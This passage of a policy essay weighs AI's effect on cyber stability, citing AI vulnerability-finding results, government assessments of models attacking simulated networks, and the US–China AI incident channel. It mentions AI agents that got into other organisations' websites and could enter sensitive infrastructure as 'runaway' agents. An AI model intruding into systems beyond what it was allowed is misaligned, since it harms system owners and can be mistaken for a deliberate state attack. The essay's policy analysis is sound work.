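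The strength of this incentive depends on how often two searchers find the same flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite inconclusive research suggesting that rediscovery was uncommon when people did the searching. Countries are also unequally exposed to the flaws they share. A country that does most things online has more to lose from a Windows flaw than North Korea does.

### Evidence from AI-assisted defence

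The case for stability depends on AI finding flaws that attackers might use and helping people repair them before an attack. There is good evidence that it can find and repair flaws. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition that the American defence research agency DARPA finished in August 2025, rival systems found, exploited and patched vulnerabilities in real open-source projects without human help. A competition can't show how many maintainers would accept such patches, or how soon users would install them.

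Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent from its DeepMind and Project Zero teams, comes closer to a real-world test. In July 2025 it found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that only attackers knew about. The developers patched it before anyone exploited it. Google called this the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a flaw. The defender's tool found the same flaw that attackers held, as would happen if their searches overlapped. But this is one success, reported by Google itself, which has some of the best security staff in the world.

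Evidence from ordinary companies is weaker. IBM found in 2024 that companies that used AI and automation extensively in security saved over $2 million per breach on average. Companies that buy these tools may also be better run, so the tools may not account for all of the saving.

The NCSC's assessments suggest that AI could help both attackers and defenders. In March 2026 it reported that, over 18 months, the best public models had gone from making almost no progress in an attack on its simulated business network to completing more than half of the attack. None finished, and their attacks were fairly easy to detect. In April its head, Richard Horne, warned that AI would at first expose organisations that had neglected basic security measures. The agency still thinks AI can be good for security overall, provided defenders adopt it at least as quickly as attackers do. It has since published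 a plan called Cyber Shield, in which AI agents would look for weaknesses and defend systems together in real time.

Part of the March assessment is already out of date, since Kimi K3 completed the AI Security Institute's simulated network test in July. The test had no active defenders, so it can't show whether newer models are quieter. The July result matters a great deal to weaker organisations, because noise helps them detect an attack only if somebody is watching.

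On this evidence, wider possession is likely to make relations more stable between well-run organisations that repair their systems quickly, but to leave everyone else more exposed at first. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* also expects attackers to benefit in the short term and defenders in the long term. It argues that AI makes cyber operations more efficient but not more effective, which is consistent with Slayton's account of Stuxnet. More efficient attacks could still badly harm a small company, even if they never changed the outcome of a war.

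### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

Washington and Beijing both have reason to fear attackers that neither controls. When they agreed in May 2026 to talk about AI, both were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* reports that Bessent said the two sides would meet within four to eight weeks to discuss a "protocol" for keeping powerful models from non-state actors.

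In September, Presidents Trump and Xi made a less ambitious agreement, to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche on why a channel might help. If AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure, as OpenAI's agents had got into other organisations' websites, neither government would have a clear way to assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

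The channel therefore addresses mistaken attribution between the two governments more than the spread of models to others. A warning is useful only if the recipient believes it, and the recipient may not, because a government could blame a deliberate attack on a runaway agent. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by mid-November neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. An existing hotline has a discouraging record. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that Beijing suspended it in August 2022 after an American politician visited Taiwan, and that the two sides have used it little since agreeing to restore it in 2023.

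There is also a practical obstacle. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a gap in both countries between the people who know how to test models and those with the authority to act on the results. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes including technical officials and industry, agreeing on what counts as an incident, and reviewing each incident afterwards.

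When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That could reduce the risk of a machine escalating a conflict, but it doesn't limit anyone else's access to models. Before the trip, Bessent said the two countries' interests "will not always coincide", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

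Separate American and Chinese policies are better evidence of a common interest. American companies restrict their most capable cyber models, Beijing has proposed banning the export of AI attack tools, and Chinese developers have begun weakening the offensive abilities of new models. Each government also has selfish reasons for these restrictions. Charles Li, an analyst quoted by Ding and Anderson, says Beijing increasingly sees these abilities as strategic assets. A government with that view would keep them from criminals, but also from Washington and middle powers that want them for defence.

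The US and Chinese governments could both restrict the same models without trusting each other or signing an agreement. Beijing would have a stronger reason to restrict them if it thought attackers were using Chinese models against Chinese targets.
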